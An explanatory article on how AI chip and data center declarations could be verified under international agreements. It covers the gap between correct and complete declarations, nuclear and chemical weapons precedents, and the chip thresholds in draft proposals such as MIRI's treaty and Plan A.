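# Declarations of AI data centers and the problem of undeclared facilities

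## What is an AI data center declaration, and why can a true one be incomplete?

An AI data center declaration is a formal report in which a company or a state lists its large computing sites, with the location and number of AI chips at each. Many proposals for governing advanced AI start from such a list, because a government that wants to limit or license the training of the most powerful systems has to know where that training could happen. Inspectors can visit a listed site and count the chips, but most of the difficulty with declarations comes from sites that inspectors can't visit because nobody has told them about them.

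### Chips, data centers and training runs

An AI chip is a processor that performs very many calculations at the same time. Training and running an AI model consist mostly of calculations that can be done at the same time, so AI chips do this work far better than an ordinary computer's central processor, as AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* explains. Companies install thousands of these chips in data centers, which are large buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling equipment. According to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from the research organization Epoch AI, the largest by power capacity as of November 2026 is the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego draws on average.

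A training run is the long computation that produces a model. Its size is the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform on decimal numbers, counted in FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. The method in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* is to divide a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiply by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100's peak rate as 1,979 trillion operations per second. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would need 29 days for a computation the size of Grok 4's, and longer in practice because real runs never sustain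 the peak rate. The unit is rough because it ignores memory and software, and Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training and less accurate for running finished models.

Chips are easier to count than data or algorithms, though these matter as well. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, compares six resources that AI development needs by how specific each is to AI and how much physical space it takes up. High-end chips are fairly specific to AI and take up a fair amount of space. Datasets and algorithms take up almost no space. Electricity needs power plants, but it has so many other uses that accounting for all of it would mean inspecting a lot of unrelated activity. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that people can copy data and algorithms but not chips, and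 that a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

For these reasons, chips are easier to count than the alternatives, though not necessarily easy. This advantage also shrinks over time because, as chips get faster and algorithms more efficient, a given level of AI capability needs fewer chips. A gap in the count that was harmless one year may therefore matter a few years later.

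### Correct and complete

Under Baker and colleagues' scheme, organizations would declare their large groups of chips and how they use them. "Large" means thousands of high-end chips, or the amount of computing that many chips can do over several months, though the exact threshold is a separate question. The list of sites is less sensitive than the rest of the declaration because it contains no models or code. An enemy could in principle use it to pick targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union ran a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

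Suppose an operator declares three sites, with 60,000, 40,000 and 25,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors visit all three and count exactly those numbers. The declaration is correct, but it is incomplete because the operator also keeps 30,000 H100-equivalents in a converted factory that it did not report. Even weekly inspections of the three listed sites for a year would not make it complete. At their rated speed, the chips in the factory could finish a computation the size of Grok 4's in a little over three months.

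Inspectors can determine whether a declaration is correct by visiting the sites it names. To judge whether it is complete, someone has to search sites it does not name or compare it with a total from another source, such as the number of chips manufacturers have shipped. The terms "correct" and "complete" come from nuclear safeguards, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to check states' declarations for both.

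True declarations can be incomplete even when no one hides a facility, because the rules may not require everyone with AI hardware to declare it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A rule that bound only the leading developers would therefore miss a lot, even if they all answered honestly. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Whoever controls the rest could also train models with it.

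### Why attestation does not close the gap

One way to check a declaration is attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its identity, its state or the software it runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes one version. The manufacturer fuses secret keys into the chip. When the chip starts, it accepts only basic software that carries a valid signature, a step known as secure boot. It then produces signed reports, which a protected part of the server's main processor verifies. Baker and colleagues outline how chips could also sign certificates of their work, for instance that a certain model was produced from certain code and data. Secure boot might also stop an operator from deleting unfavorable certificates or failing to issue them.

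Suppose the three declared sites use such chips, and their certificates are all genuine and together cover every hour of every chip at those sites. The converted factory has sent no certificates, but nobody notices because nobody was expecting any from it.

A claim about a single model can be incomplete in the same way. A developer might prove that a model's final training run took place entirely on attested chips. That proof would not cover where the training data came from, and other models may have generated much of it, which takes a lot of computing. It also would not cover the experiments that taught the developer how to set up the run, which can use more computing than the run itself. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to research and experiments, and a smaller part to final training runs. Unmonitored chips could do all this preparatory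 work, and the claim about the final run would still be true.

The limit is clearest when a developer wants to prove a negative, such as that it has trained no model with more than some number of FLOP. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains how the developer could produce receipts for all the work its data centers did, show that none of it contributed to such a model, and show that the FLOP in the receipts add up to the data centers' total capacity. If the declared chips can do C operations per second and the period lasts T seconds, the receipts must add up to about C × T FLOP. Undeclared chips are missing from both totals, so in the example the receipts would match the capacity of the declared 125,000 H100-equivalents even though the operator has 155,000.

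Even when the chips are known, the declared amount of computation can be imprecise. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator who declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, because the chips repeated some calculations to save memory.

Devices outside the chip have the same limitation. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current flowing into an AI chip with a coil and fitted a statistical model to the readings from permitted work. The model then flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five different ways. This is a strong result, but it applies only to chips fitted with a coil. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted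 Processors*, designed a device to record all data entering and leaving a data center, but excluded undeclared chips from the scope of their work.

A partial exception is that manufacturers could build tamper-proof chips that block prohibited work, or that slow down unless they regularly receive a fresh license. The lock would work wherever the chip was installed, including in a converted factory. But Baker and colleagues note that somebody would first have to find the chip factories, and perhaps the older chips without locks. They also doubt that the security features in current and next-generation chips would hold against a determined state. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

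### Four things to verify

Baker and colleagues break verification down into four goals to show where each of these tools applies. The right-hand column shows how each goal applies to the operator with three declared sites.

| Goal | What the verifier has to establish | How the operator could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | Declared work took place as described | Pass off a training run as weather simulation |
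| 1.B | Declared work meets the rules | Openly declare a model that lacks a required safety test, and hope nobody notices |
| 2.A | Known chips did no large amount of undeclared work | Run a secret training job at the largest declared site |
| 2.B | No large hidden stock of chips exists | Keep the converted factory off the list |

The first two statements concern whether the declared uses comply with the rules, and the other two concern whether there are undeclared uses. If all four are true, the operator has not broken the rules on a large scale. Certificates, current sensors and network recorders help check the first three. The factory falls under 2.B, which Baker and colleagues divide further into chips hidden inside known data centers and chips at separate sites.

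Verifying some rules requires meeting only the last goal. For example, if an agreement just capped how much computing power each party may own, it would not matter how the chips were used, and verification would require only a declaration and a check that nothing large is missing from it.

For broader rules the four goals stand or fall together, because a violator has to get past only one of them. Say a scheme would catch 95 percent of cheating at known sites but only 20 percent of hidden sites. A rational cheat builds the hidden site, and the scheme's real detection rate is about 20 percent. (Hiding a data center costs extra, which might push some cheats back toward the riskier option.)

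In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sorted the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements and found more attention to controlling chips already under supervision than to tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. They conclude that if hidden facilities go undetected, an agreement covers only the computing power that its parties choose to disclose. They don't recommend that researchers work only on detection, since progress there may be harder.

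### Three ways to fall short

A declared chip count can fall short of the real count in different ways, and a check that works well against one kind of undercount may be useless against another.

An operator may have extra chips at a site it has declared. For example, it might list 25,000 chips and keep another 10,000 behind a partition wall. This declaration is incorrect as well as incomplete, because the figure for that site is false. Inspectors at least know the site's location, and routine inspections that count chips could help detect the extra ones. Design information verification, an IAEA practice, could also help. Inspectors compare a building with its plans, preferably during construction, to check for hidden rooms.

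A true declaration can also become outdated when chips leave the site. If trucks take away 15,000 chips after a January declaration, a recount in March will reveal the loss but not where the chips went, and the operator may say that they broke down and were scrapped. Cameras at the site help, but Baker and colleagues describe a fuller solution, which is to verify the chain of custody. Inspectors follow random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, using identity marks that are hard to fake. Chips sold before the tracking began are harder to account for, though inspectors could perhaps find out later where many of them are.

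Inspectors cannot find an undeclared site by counting chips at the declared ones. They need evidence from chip accounting, which compares the number of chips produced with the number declared, exported or destroyed, or from satellite images, short-notice inspections of suspect sites, and people who know about the hidden site. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and inspections as supplements, because a well-hidden facility could escape both. They expect more from whistleblowers and chain-of-custody checks, which could still work if the operator scattered its chips over many small sites. Hiding a site also takes more accomplices than hiding a computing job at a known site, including builders, equipment suppliers and purchasing staff. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes straight from the factory into a supervised facility, inspectors have to find hidden chips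 only once, when the agreement begins.

An operator can also combine these methods. Five thousand extra chips at each declared site, another few thousand trucked away and a modest unlisted building might each fall below the level that raises an alarm, yet together be enough for a large training run. Baker and colleagues suggest a margin for such cases, for example setting the alarm level for each goal at half the amount the rules as a whole are meant to catch. That level is still too high if the operator uses more than two hiding places.

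## What do nuclear and chemical declarations show about hidden sites?

States have declared nuclear material to the IAEA since the early 1970s and chemical weapons to a separate agency since 1997. Several left out things they were supposed to declare. How those omissions were discovered helps show what a declaration of AI chips could achieve.

### What states declare

Nearly every state without nuclear weapons has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and so promised never to make them. The treaty also requires each of these states to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Under this agreement, the state must report every facility that holds nuclear material, except uranium mines, mills and certain waste sites, and must keep accounts of the material at each reported facility (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*).

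Facility operators measure the nuclear material, and the state reports the results. According to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), a facility's inventory lists the material's type, quantity, location and form (such as pellets or gas), along with any changes since the last report. Under the standard text of the agreements, the state has 30 days after the end of each month to report changes in its stocks. Facilities usually take a full inventory about once a year.

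IAEA inspectors check these accounts by counting and weighing containers and taking samples for laboratories. They leave cameras and seals so they don't have to recount everything on the next visit. They come every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon, and make some extra visits at random times. They aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope that makes uranium explosive) in highly enriched uranium. For the most sensitive material, they take enough measurements to have a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting such a loss. Some critics think a bomb could need only an eighth to a half as much material.

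The Chemical Weapons Convention, administered by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), works in a similar way. Within 30 days of joining, a member must declare the locations and quantities of its chemical weapons and the plants that made them. Every year it must also declare industrial plants that handle certain chemicals above set amounts, because some chemicals used in ordinary products are also ingredients of poison gas. A government office called the National Authority collects this information from companies. OPCW inspectors verify the weapons, watch their destruction and visit a selection of the industrial plants.

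In both systems the state writes the list and the inspectors start from it.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

In the 1980s Iraq declared nuclear material to the IAEA, and inspectors checked it, while the government built a weapons program that it did not declare. Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, a research center near Baghdad, in buildings close to the declared reactors that inspectors regularly visited. Baker writes that Iraq nearly succeeded in making a weapon. The IAEA learned the program's size only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors powers well beyond their usual ones.

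The inspectors had done the job governments gave them, which was to check declared material. Baker cites experts who give several reasons why governments defined the job so narrowly. Negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find and report any secret facilities, and they thought most states would find it too hard to build a complete nuclear fuel cycle on their own. Many governments also saw short-notice inspections as infringing their sovereignty.

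Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret nuclear facilities while under comprehensive safeguards agreements, and ordinary inspections missed them too. But Baker found no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under safeguards. (Iraq planned to after it invaded Kuwait, but gave up when bombing destroyed other equipment it needed.) Inspections seem to have made declared sites a bad place to cheat, so states that wanted a bomb cheated elsewhere. An AI developer facing strict chip counts at its known data centers would have the same incentive to cheat elsewhere.

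After Iraq, governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, a supplement to the safeguards agreement whose model text dates from 1997. A state that adopts it has to declare much more:

- uranium mines and mills, and more of its nuclear waste sites
- factories that make relevant equipment, such as centrifuges for enriching uranium
- nuclear research that uses no nuclear material
- the other buildings on a nuclear site
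- nuclear facilities that have closed

The state must formally report on these once a year. Inspectors can visit them with 24 hours' notice, and can also go to places the state has not declared under certain conditions.

Many of these places contain no nuclear material, but they could help inspectors find a site that does. A secret enrichment plant needs centrifuges. If the state declares the factory that makes them, inspectors can go there and ask where the centrifuges went. If the state leaves the factory out and someone finds it, the omission is strong evidence, since a state rarely has an innocent reason to hide a factory it is obliged to declare. The same discovery would have been much less suspicious under the old rules.

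More than half of the treaty's members without nuclear weapons have adopted the Protocol. For states that have not, the IAEA draws no conclusion about whether undeclared facilities exist. Even with the Protocol, a conclusion can take years. In its statement for 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states that had both a safeguards agreement and the Protocol in force. Baker knows of no major failure under the Protocol but considers it nearly untested. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapon while applying the Protocol, and inspectors found traces of undeclared work there.

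### South Africa's old records

South Africa was an easier case because its government wanted to convince the inspectors. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and sent the IAEA its first inventory that October. But a pilot plant at Valindaba, near Pretoria, had made highly enriched uranium without international inspection between 1978 and 1990. To judge whether the inventory was complete, the IAEA had to work out how much the plant had produced in those years.

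They did this mainly from the plant's old operating records. An enrichment plant takes in natural uranium and separates it into a small amount of enriched product and a large amount of waste. The uranium-235 that goes in has to come out again. Let F, P and W be the amounts of feed, product and waste, and f, p and w the fraction of uranium-235 in each. Then, apart from losses,

F × f = P × p + W × w

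Inspectors who know the feed and the waste can calculate the product and compare it with the declared amount.

But a small error in the waste records makes a large difference to the calculated product. Suppose a plant has discarded 400 tonnes of waste, and its records put the uranium-235 content at 0.46 percent when the true figure is 0.45 percent. Its product would then contain 40 kg more uranium-235 than calculated, which is more than a significant quantity.

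The IAEA's first calculations for Valindaba left an apparent discrepancy. In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and had dismantled them before it joined the treaty. The physicist David Albright estimated that each contained about 55 kg of highly enriched uranium. The government had included this uranium in its 1991 inventory without disclosing its use. After the announcement, it gave inspectors access to more records, sites and former staff. In September 1993, the IAEA reported that the amount the plant could have produced was consistent with the declaration.

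That finding did not rule out an omission smaller than the errors in the old measurements. The IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use, even though the program was small and already shut down and the government was helping.

### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, just after a chemical attack killed more than 1,000 people in Eastern Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. Under Russian and American pressure, it agreed to disclose its stockpile to avert air strikes (RTHK, 2026). It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, 27 production facilities and 26 locations. According to the OPCW's monthly report published in May, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), other states have destroyed all the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014, and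 inspectors have verified the destruction of all 27 facilities.

An OPCW team then spent more than a decade on gaps and contradictions in the declaration, which Syria amended more than a dozen times. Of the 26 issues the team raised, 19 were still open in December 2024, days after the fall of President Bashar al-Assad (OPCW, 2024). They concerned large amounts of weapons that Syria might never have declared, and others that it had declared but whose fate nobody could verify.

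Pressure from other states had not helped much. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the open issues. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the member states suspended some of its rights. By then they had good reason to believe the declaration was incomplete, but they could not tell from this where the missing weapons were.

The new government let inspectors search. The OPCW had information on more than 100 further locations possibly involved in the program, and by May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that in May they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, some of the type used at Ghouta. A Syrian official quoted in Al-Bab's *Syria arrests 18 chemical weapons suspects* (2026) put the total at more than 70 and said there were also ingredients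 for the nerve agent sarin.

Syria added 42 of the bombs to its declaration and destroyed them in August. This was the first destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria that the OPCW had verified since 2014, according to the Syrian state news agency (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). The agency has since reported that Syria gave the OPCW around 100,000 documents on the old program (Jeles, 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*) and, on November 26, announced the destruction of a first chemical missile (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*).

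The search continues, and in early November inspectors identified what they believe is more equipment from the program. Even when a government cooperates, items can go missing. After Syria told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders in the Aleppo area, they disappeared from their location, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

Political decisions have also moved faster than verification. The OPCW noted in May that Syria had completed none of the measures demanded in 2020, but in July it restored Syria's voting rights, citing a "significant change in circumstances", according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Russia, Assad's former ally, still disputes the case against his government. In The National's *Syria breaks with Assad era as it begins destroying chemical weapon materials* (2026), Russia's UN ambassador accuses the OPCW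 of dragging out the process for more than a decade and calls for "clear, verifiable evidence".

### What the barite was for

Declarations can be useful even when they are false. Baker argues that a duty to report forces a cheating state to tell more detailed lies, which are easier to disprove. An inspector would need to know about many bases to disprove a state's total number of missiles, but if the state has to report the number at each base, a visit to one base could be enough.

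In 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria, that Western intelligence agencies believed was a secret reactor. The IAEA examined Syria's purchases and found that the country's atomic energy agency had bought large quantities of barite between 2002 and 2006. Barite is a heavy mineral that builders can add to concrete to block radiation. Syria said the barite was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but it provided no supporting documents, and the shipping papers listed the purpose as acid filtration. Syria also stopped the deliveries after the bombing and left the rest of the order uncollected, which is hard to explain if hospitals needed it. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had "very likely" been a reactor.

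The barite was only part of the evidence, and it did not lead anyone to Dair Alzour. The IAEA was already investigating the remains of a suspect building there when it compared Syria's account with the shipping papers. A false account of AI chips might be exposed in the same way. An operator who says that 15,000 missing chips were scrapped would have to name a recycling company, and that company would have its own records of what it received. Someone would have to ask for those records, and they would not show where the chips really were.

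### Where the first clues came from

The IAEA has investigated undeclared nuclear facilities in four states (Syria, North Korea, Iran and Iraq), and its normal procedures did not provide the main lead in any of them. Baker found that the inquiries in the first three began mainly or entirely with tips from national intelligence agencies. The tips about Syria came after the facility there was bombed. In Iran, tips revealed the first two facilities, although many people credit an Iranian dissident group with that discovery. Iran disclosed a third facility itself, reportedly because it had learned that Western agencies already knew about it. Iraq was the exception because inspectors there had special postwar powers.

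Even if these four cases were a random sample, they would be compatible with tips starting anywhere from about a fifth to nearly all of such inquiries. They aren't a random sample, because the list can't include secret facilities that nobody has found. We therefore can't use them to estimate what share of hidden facilities intelligence agencies detect. They show only that the agencies provided most of the leads in the cases we know about. Nearly all of the cases also come from states where the Additional Protocol was not in force, so they provide little evidence of how well the IAEA would do with the wider powers it grants.

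Baker does have other reasons to think the tips matter. The experts he consulted agreed that they do, and intelligence agencies can spy, intercept communications and track trade in ways the IAEA can't. But no treaty obliges intelligence agencies to share what they learn, and a government can dismiss a rival's tip as disinformation. This is partly why an inspection by an international body is useful even when an intelligence agency already knows what it would find.

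An AI agreement would probably depend on tips in the same way, at least at first. Before signing, states that don't trust one another might therefore want to be sure that their own agencies could spot a hidden data center.

### How the IAEA combines its sources

The IAEA no longer relies so heavily on the declaration. According to Krawec, it reviews each state about once a year using three kinds of information: what the state reports, what inspectors find, and everything else, including public sources and information from other states. Analysts look for contradictions among them, like the one between Syria's account of the barite and the shipping papers.

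To gather public information, the IAEA built a database called the Open Source Information System. Twice a day it collects news reports, company announcements, scientific articles, social media posts and other material that matches a list of nuclear keywords. Software tags each item by country and facility and predicts how relevant it is. Analysts then confirm or discard the items for the countries assigned to them, which takes each analyst five minutes to an hour a day. States can also volunteer information, such as shipping routes, or report more often than once a year.

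Krawec assessed whether 24 of the IAEA's tools could work for AI. A public database of this kind was among the most feasible, because independent researchers could build it without permission from any state or company. Voluntary reporting ranked in the middle. Itemized hardware inventories for each data center were much harder, because a central body would need the power to demand them. The declaration itself is therefore not among the easiest tools to start with. A database could collect clues about undeclared sites before any agreement existed, but there would be no official list to compare them with.

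### How similar are chips to uranium?

Chips leave no telltale particles, which is the biggest difference for anyone looking for a hidden site. Enriching uranium scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can collect by wiping a cloth over a surface. The IAEA confirmed undeclared work at three sites in Iran this way. The particles can last a long time. In September 2025, 18 years after Dair Alzour was bombed, the IAEA reported finding processed uranium at a Syrian site with suspected links to it. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. If an operator emptied a secret data center before inspectors arrived, the inspectors might find heavy power cables and cooling pipes, but many other industrial buildings have those too.

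A data center would also be fairly easy to empty. Servers, unlike a reactor, can be taken out of their racks and trucked away, so they could disappear as Syria's cylinders did. They would need another building with enough power and cooling before they could run again, which would at least slow the operator down.

Chips should be easier than uranium to track at the source, because a single company, TSMC, dominates the production of advanced chips, while many countries mine uranium. Inspectors could use TSMC's records as they used the feed records in South Africa. The arithmetic would be simpler, because they would be counting separate objects instead of estimating the uranium-235 in hundreds of tonnes of waste. The harder part would be tracing millions of chips that companies sold and resold before anyone was keeping track, whereas South Africa's total came from one small plant.

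Other differences affect the rest of an agreement more than the search for hidden sites. An AI inspector may have to work out what a chip has been computing without seeing trade secrets, and nuclear inspectors have never had to do anything like that. But inspectors can establish that a site exists and holds 30,000 chips without seeing any code. The nuclear comparison is therefore closer for checking that a declaration is complete than for checking how chips are used.

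States may also be less willing to pay for AI verification than for nuclear verification. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, and governments accepted nuclear inspections after they saw the danger in the Cuban Missile Crisis. Baker judged in 2023 that AI was a lower priority for most governments, though he expected this could change. He advised starting with a limited system whose powers could expand quickly, since all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones.

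There is a good case for this, but the nuclear version was slow. Six years passed between the discovery of Iraq's program and the model Additional Protocol, and many states still haven't signed up. If a gap in chip declarations stayed open that long, it would become more serious every year, because fewer chips would be needed for a given capability.

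## What would operators have to declare, and what must they report already?

No treaty yet obliges states to declare their AI chips, but researchers have drafted what one could require. Under these drafts, declarations would list groups of chips by type and serial number. Some governments have asked operators for reports on large computing sites, but these reporting laws have required much less detail, mostly about electricity or total computing power.

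### What the proposals would include

In his 2023 study of nuclear verification, Baker sketched how states could account for AI chips much as they account for uranium. Each state would tell an international organization the location, technical specifications and unique identifier of each of its cutting-edge AI chips. It would report the same details for the machines that make the chips, as states under the Additional Protocol declare centrifuge factories as well as uranium. Baker wanted to show that inspectors could verify these accounts mainly with methods that states have already accepted in nuclear arms control. He did not recommend the scheme as policy, and he left open which chips it should cover.

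He also suggested allowing data-center-quality chips only at chip factories, data centers, storage sites and plants that destroy old chips, or in transit between these sites for a limited time. If inspectors found thousands of the chips in an unlisted building, that would be a violation regardless of how they were being used.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft, a full treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about one five-hundredth of the estimated training compute of Grok 4, and require approval for runs above 10²² FLOP. Each government would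 have 120 days to find every group of chips above a certain size, move it into a declared facility and submit a register to a new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body.

| Field | Baker's chip accounts (2023) | MIRI's draft agreement (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Yes | Yes |
| Owner | Not listed | Not listed |
| Chip model and count | Technical specifications of each chip | Type and quantity |
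| Serial numbers | A unique identifier for every chip | Serial number or other identifier, where available |
| Power supply | Not listed | Not listed |
| Network | Not listed | Connections between the chips |
| Transfers | Only between permitted kinds of sites, within a time limit | 14 days' notice, and the agency must approve |
| Updates | Regular, with no set interval | At least every 90 days |
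| Recipient | An international organization | The Coalition Technical Body |

The rules on transfers and scrap matter as much as the register. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors may watch a transfer, and broken chips count as working until the agency certifies their destruction. An operator who claimed to have scrapped 15,000 missing chips would therefore need a destruction certificate for them.

Neither design lists the owner. That may not matter much in an agreement between governments, since each would answer for all the chips in its territory. It would matter more in a national law, because a company can split its chips among subsidiaries or rent them from someone else, and a regulator would want to add them up. A power figure would also be useful. Nvidia's standard server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 25,000 H100s would draw up to about 32 megawatts, not counting cooling.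 If a site declared that many chips but had a 70-megawatt grid connection, inspectors would have a reason to ask what the rest was for, though the operator might just be planning to expand.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led from the University of Oxford, concentrates on what the chips compute. In its scheme, chips or network equipment would produce cryptographic commitments, which are short strings that fix the content of a file without revealing it. The operator could later show the file to a jointly controlled data center and prove that it was the original. Software there would check the file against the rules and report only the result. The operator would therefore be accountable for its code, data and models as well as its hardware. The scheme relies on other states' satellites and intelligence services to find out whether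 a state has left a site off its declaration.

In Plan A, published in July 2026, the search for chips comes before the operator's own report. The plan comes from *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*. The group presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

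According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed some of the scenario's text, the two governments would do three things:

- take joint control of the supply of new chips, so that factories ship only to licensed customers
- trace existing chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC
- move the chips to licensed data centers, called "whitesites", which the other country's auditors can inspect

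Plan A expects this to account for 98.5 percent of existing chips. Each government could check what chip owners declared against sellers' records. This is an advantage over a scheme that starts with owners' declarations, although resold chips would still be hard to trace. Baker and MIRI would have states report to an international body, while under Plan A the American and Chinese governments would inspect each other directly. Other countries would join later, with little say over the rules.

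### What counts as a large group of chips?

MIRI's draft has by far the lowest explicit threshold of these proposals. It covers any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. The draft defines an H100 as performing 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the computing threshold is 15,824 trillion operations per second. The memory threshold is 1,280 gigabytes.

Two eight-chip H100 servers are exactly at the limit, so their owner would not have to declare them unless they added a third server in the same building. Some other chips reach the memory limit first. Nvidia's H200 is as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten H200s exceed the memory limit with only ten H100-equivalents of computing power. One server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200s exceeds both limits, with about 18 H100-equivalents and 1,440 gigabytes, so a university laboratory could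 cross the threshold by buying a single machine.

Scher and colleagues added the memory limit to make it harder to spread a forbidden training run over many small groups of chips. In some methods for training at several sites, each site needs enough memory to hold a copy of the whole model.

The draft also has to define a group of chips, because otherwise an owner could put 16 chips in each of a hundred rented offices and declare none of them. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on the same job. Internet connections outside data centers are usually slower than that. The draft also bars states from breaking up a larger group to get under the threshold and from moving small groups to avoid monitoring.

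The number 16 comes from the limits on training. Suppose the chips use 8-bit arithmetic and achieve half their peak speed, which Scher and colleagues consider realistic but optimistic. Sixteen H100s would then perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. They would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, the threshold at which a run needs approval, and two years to reach 10²⁴, the threshold at which runs are banned. So someone with undeclared chips could get away with a small unapproved run, but a banned one would be impractical. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few private individuals own that many.

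This reasoning holds only while training methods stay much the same. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a threshold of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and below one after three. They mention eight as a possible lower threshold. The agency's director could make an urgent change immediately, but extending it beyond 30 days would need the approval of both the United States and China. No declaration system could keep up with a threefold fall every year for long, which is one reason the draft also bans research on more efficient training methods.

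Plan A has the same problem. Astral Codex Ten explains that if university-grade hardware became enough to train a dangerous model, the two countries could no longer make an agreement that didn't depend on trust, because anyone might be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. One reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that restricting large data centers would achieve little unless governments also stopped researchers from publishing better algorithms. Others replied that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress, and that restricting publication would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks.

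### How many sites would that cover?

A lower threshold makes training harder to hide but can greatly increase the number of sites to declare. If every site has more than T H100-equivalents, a stock of N can fill at most N/T sites. The table applies this to one million H100-equivalents, a small part of the world's total. The third column shows how many buildings an operator would need to house 30,000 H100-equivalents without any building exceeding the threshold. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' view of how hard data centers of each size are to find.

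| Threshold (H100-equivalents) | Most sites to declare, per million | Buildings needed to keep 30,000 below it | Difficulty of finding sites this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 100 | 3 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 30 | Unclear |
| 100 | 10,000 | 300 | Possibly quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | About 60,000 | 1,875 | Likely to be challenging |

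The actual numbers of sites would be much lower, because companies put most of their chips in large data centers. But even a small fraction of 60,000 sites could be more than the roughly 700 nuclear facilities the IAEA monitors.

The threshold also determines whether a hidden site breaks the rules. The operator in the earlier example had declared sites with 60,000, 40,000 and 25,000 H100-equivalents and kept 30,000 more in a converted factory. With a threshold of 100,000, it would not have to declare any of these sites, and with a threshold of 50,000, it would have to declare only the largest. The factory counts as an undeclared facility only if the threshold is below 30,000.

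Three buildings with 10,000 H100-equivalents each would probably be less convenient for a cheat today than one with 30,000, because the chips have to exchange a lot of data during training. Harack and colleagues nevertheless assume that developers will learn to train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency. They chose this pessimistic assumption so that their conclusions would hold if the technology improved. They therefore conclude that verification has to cover small data centers too.

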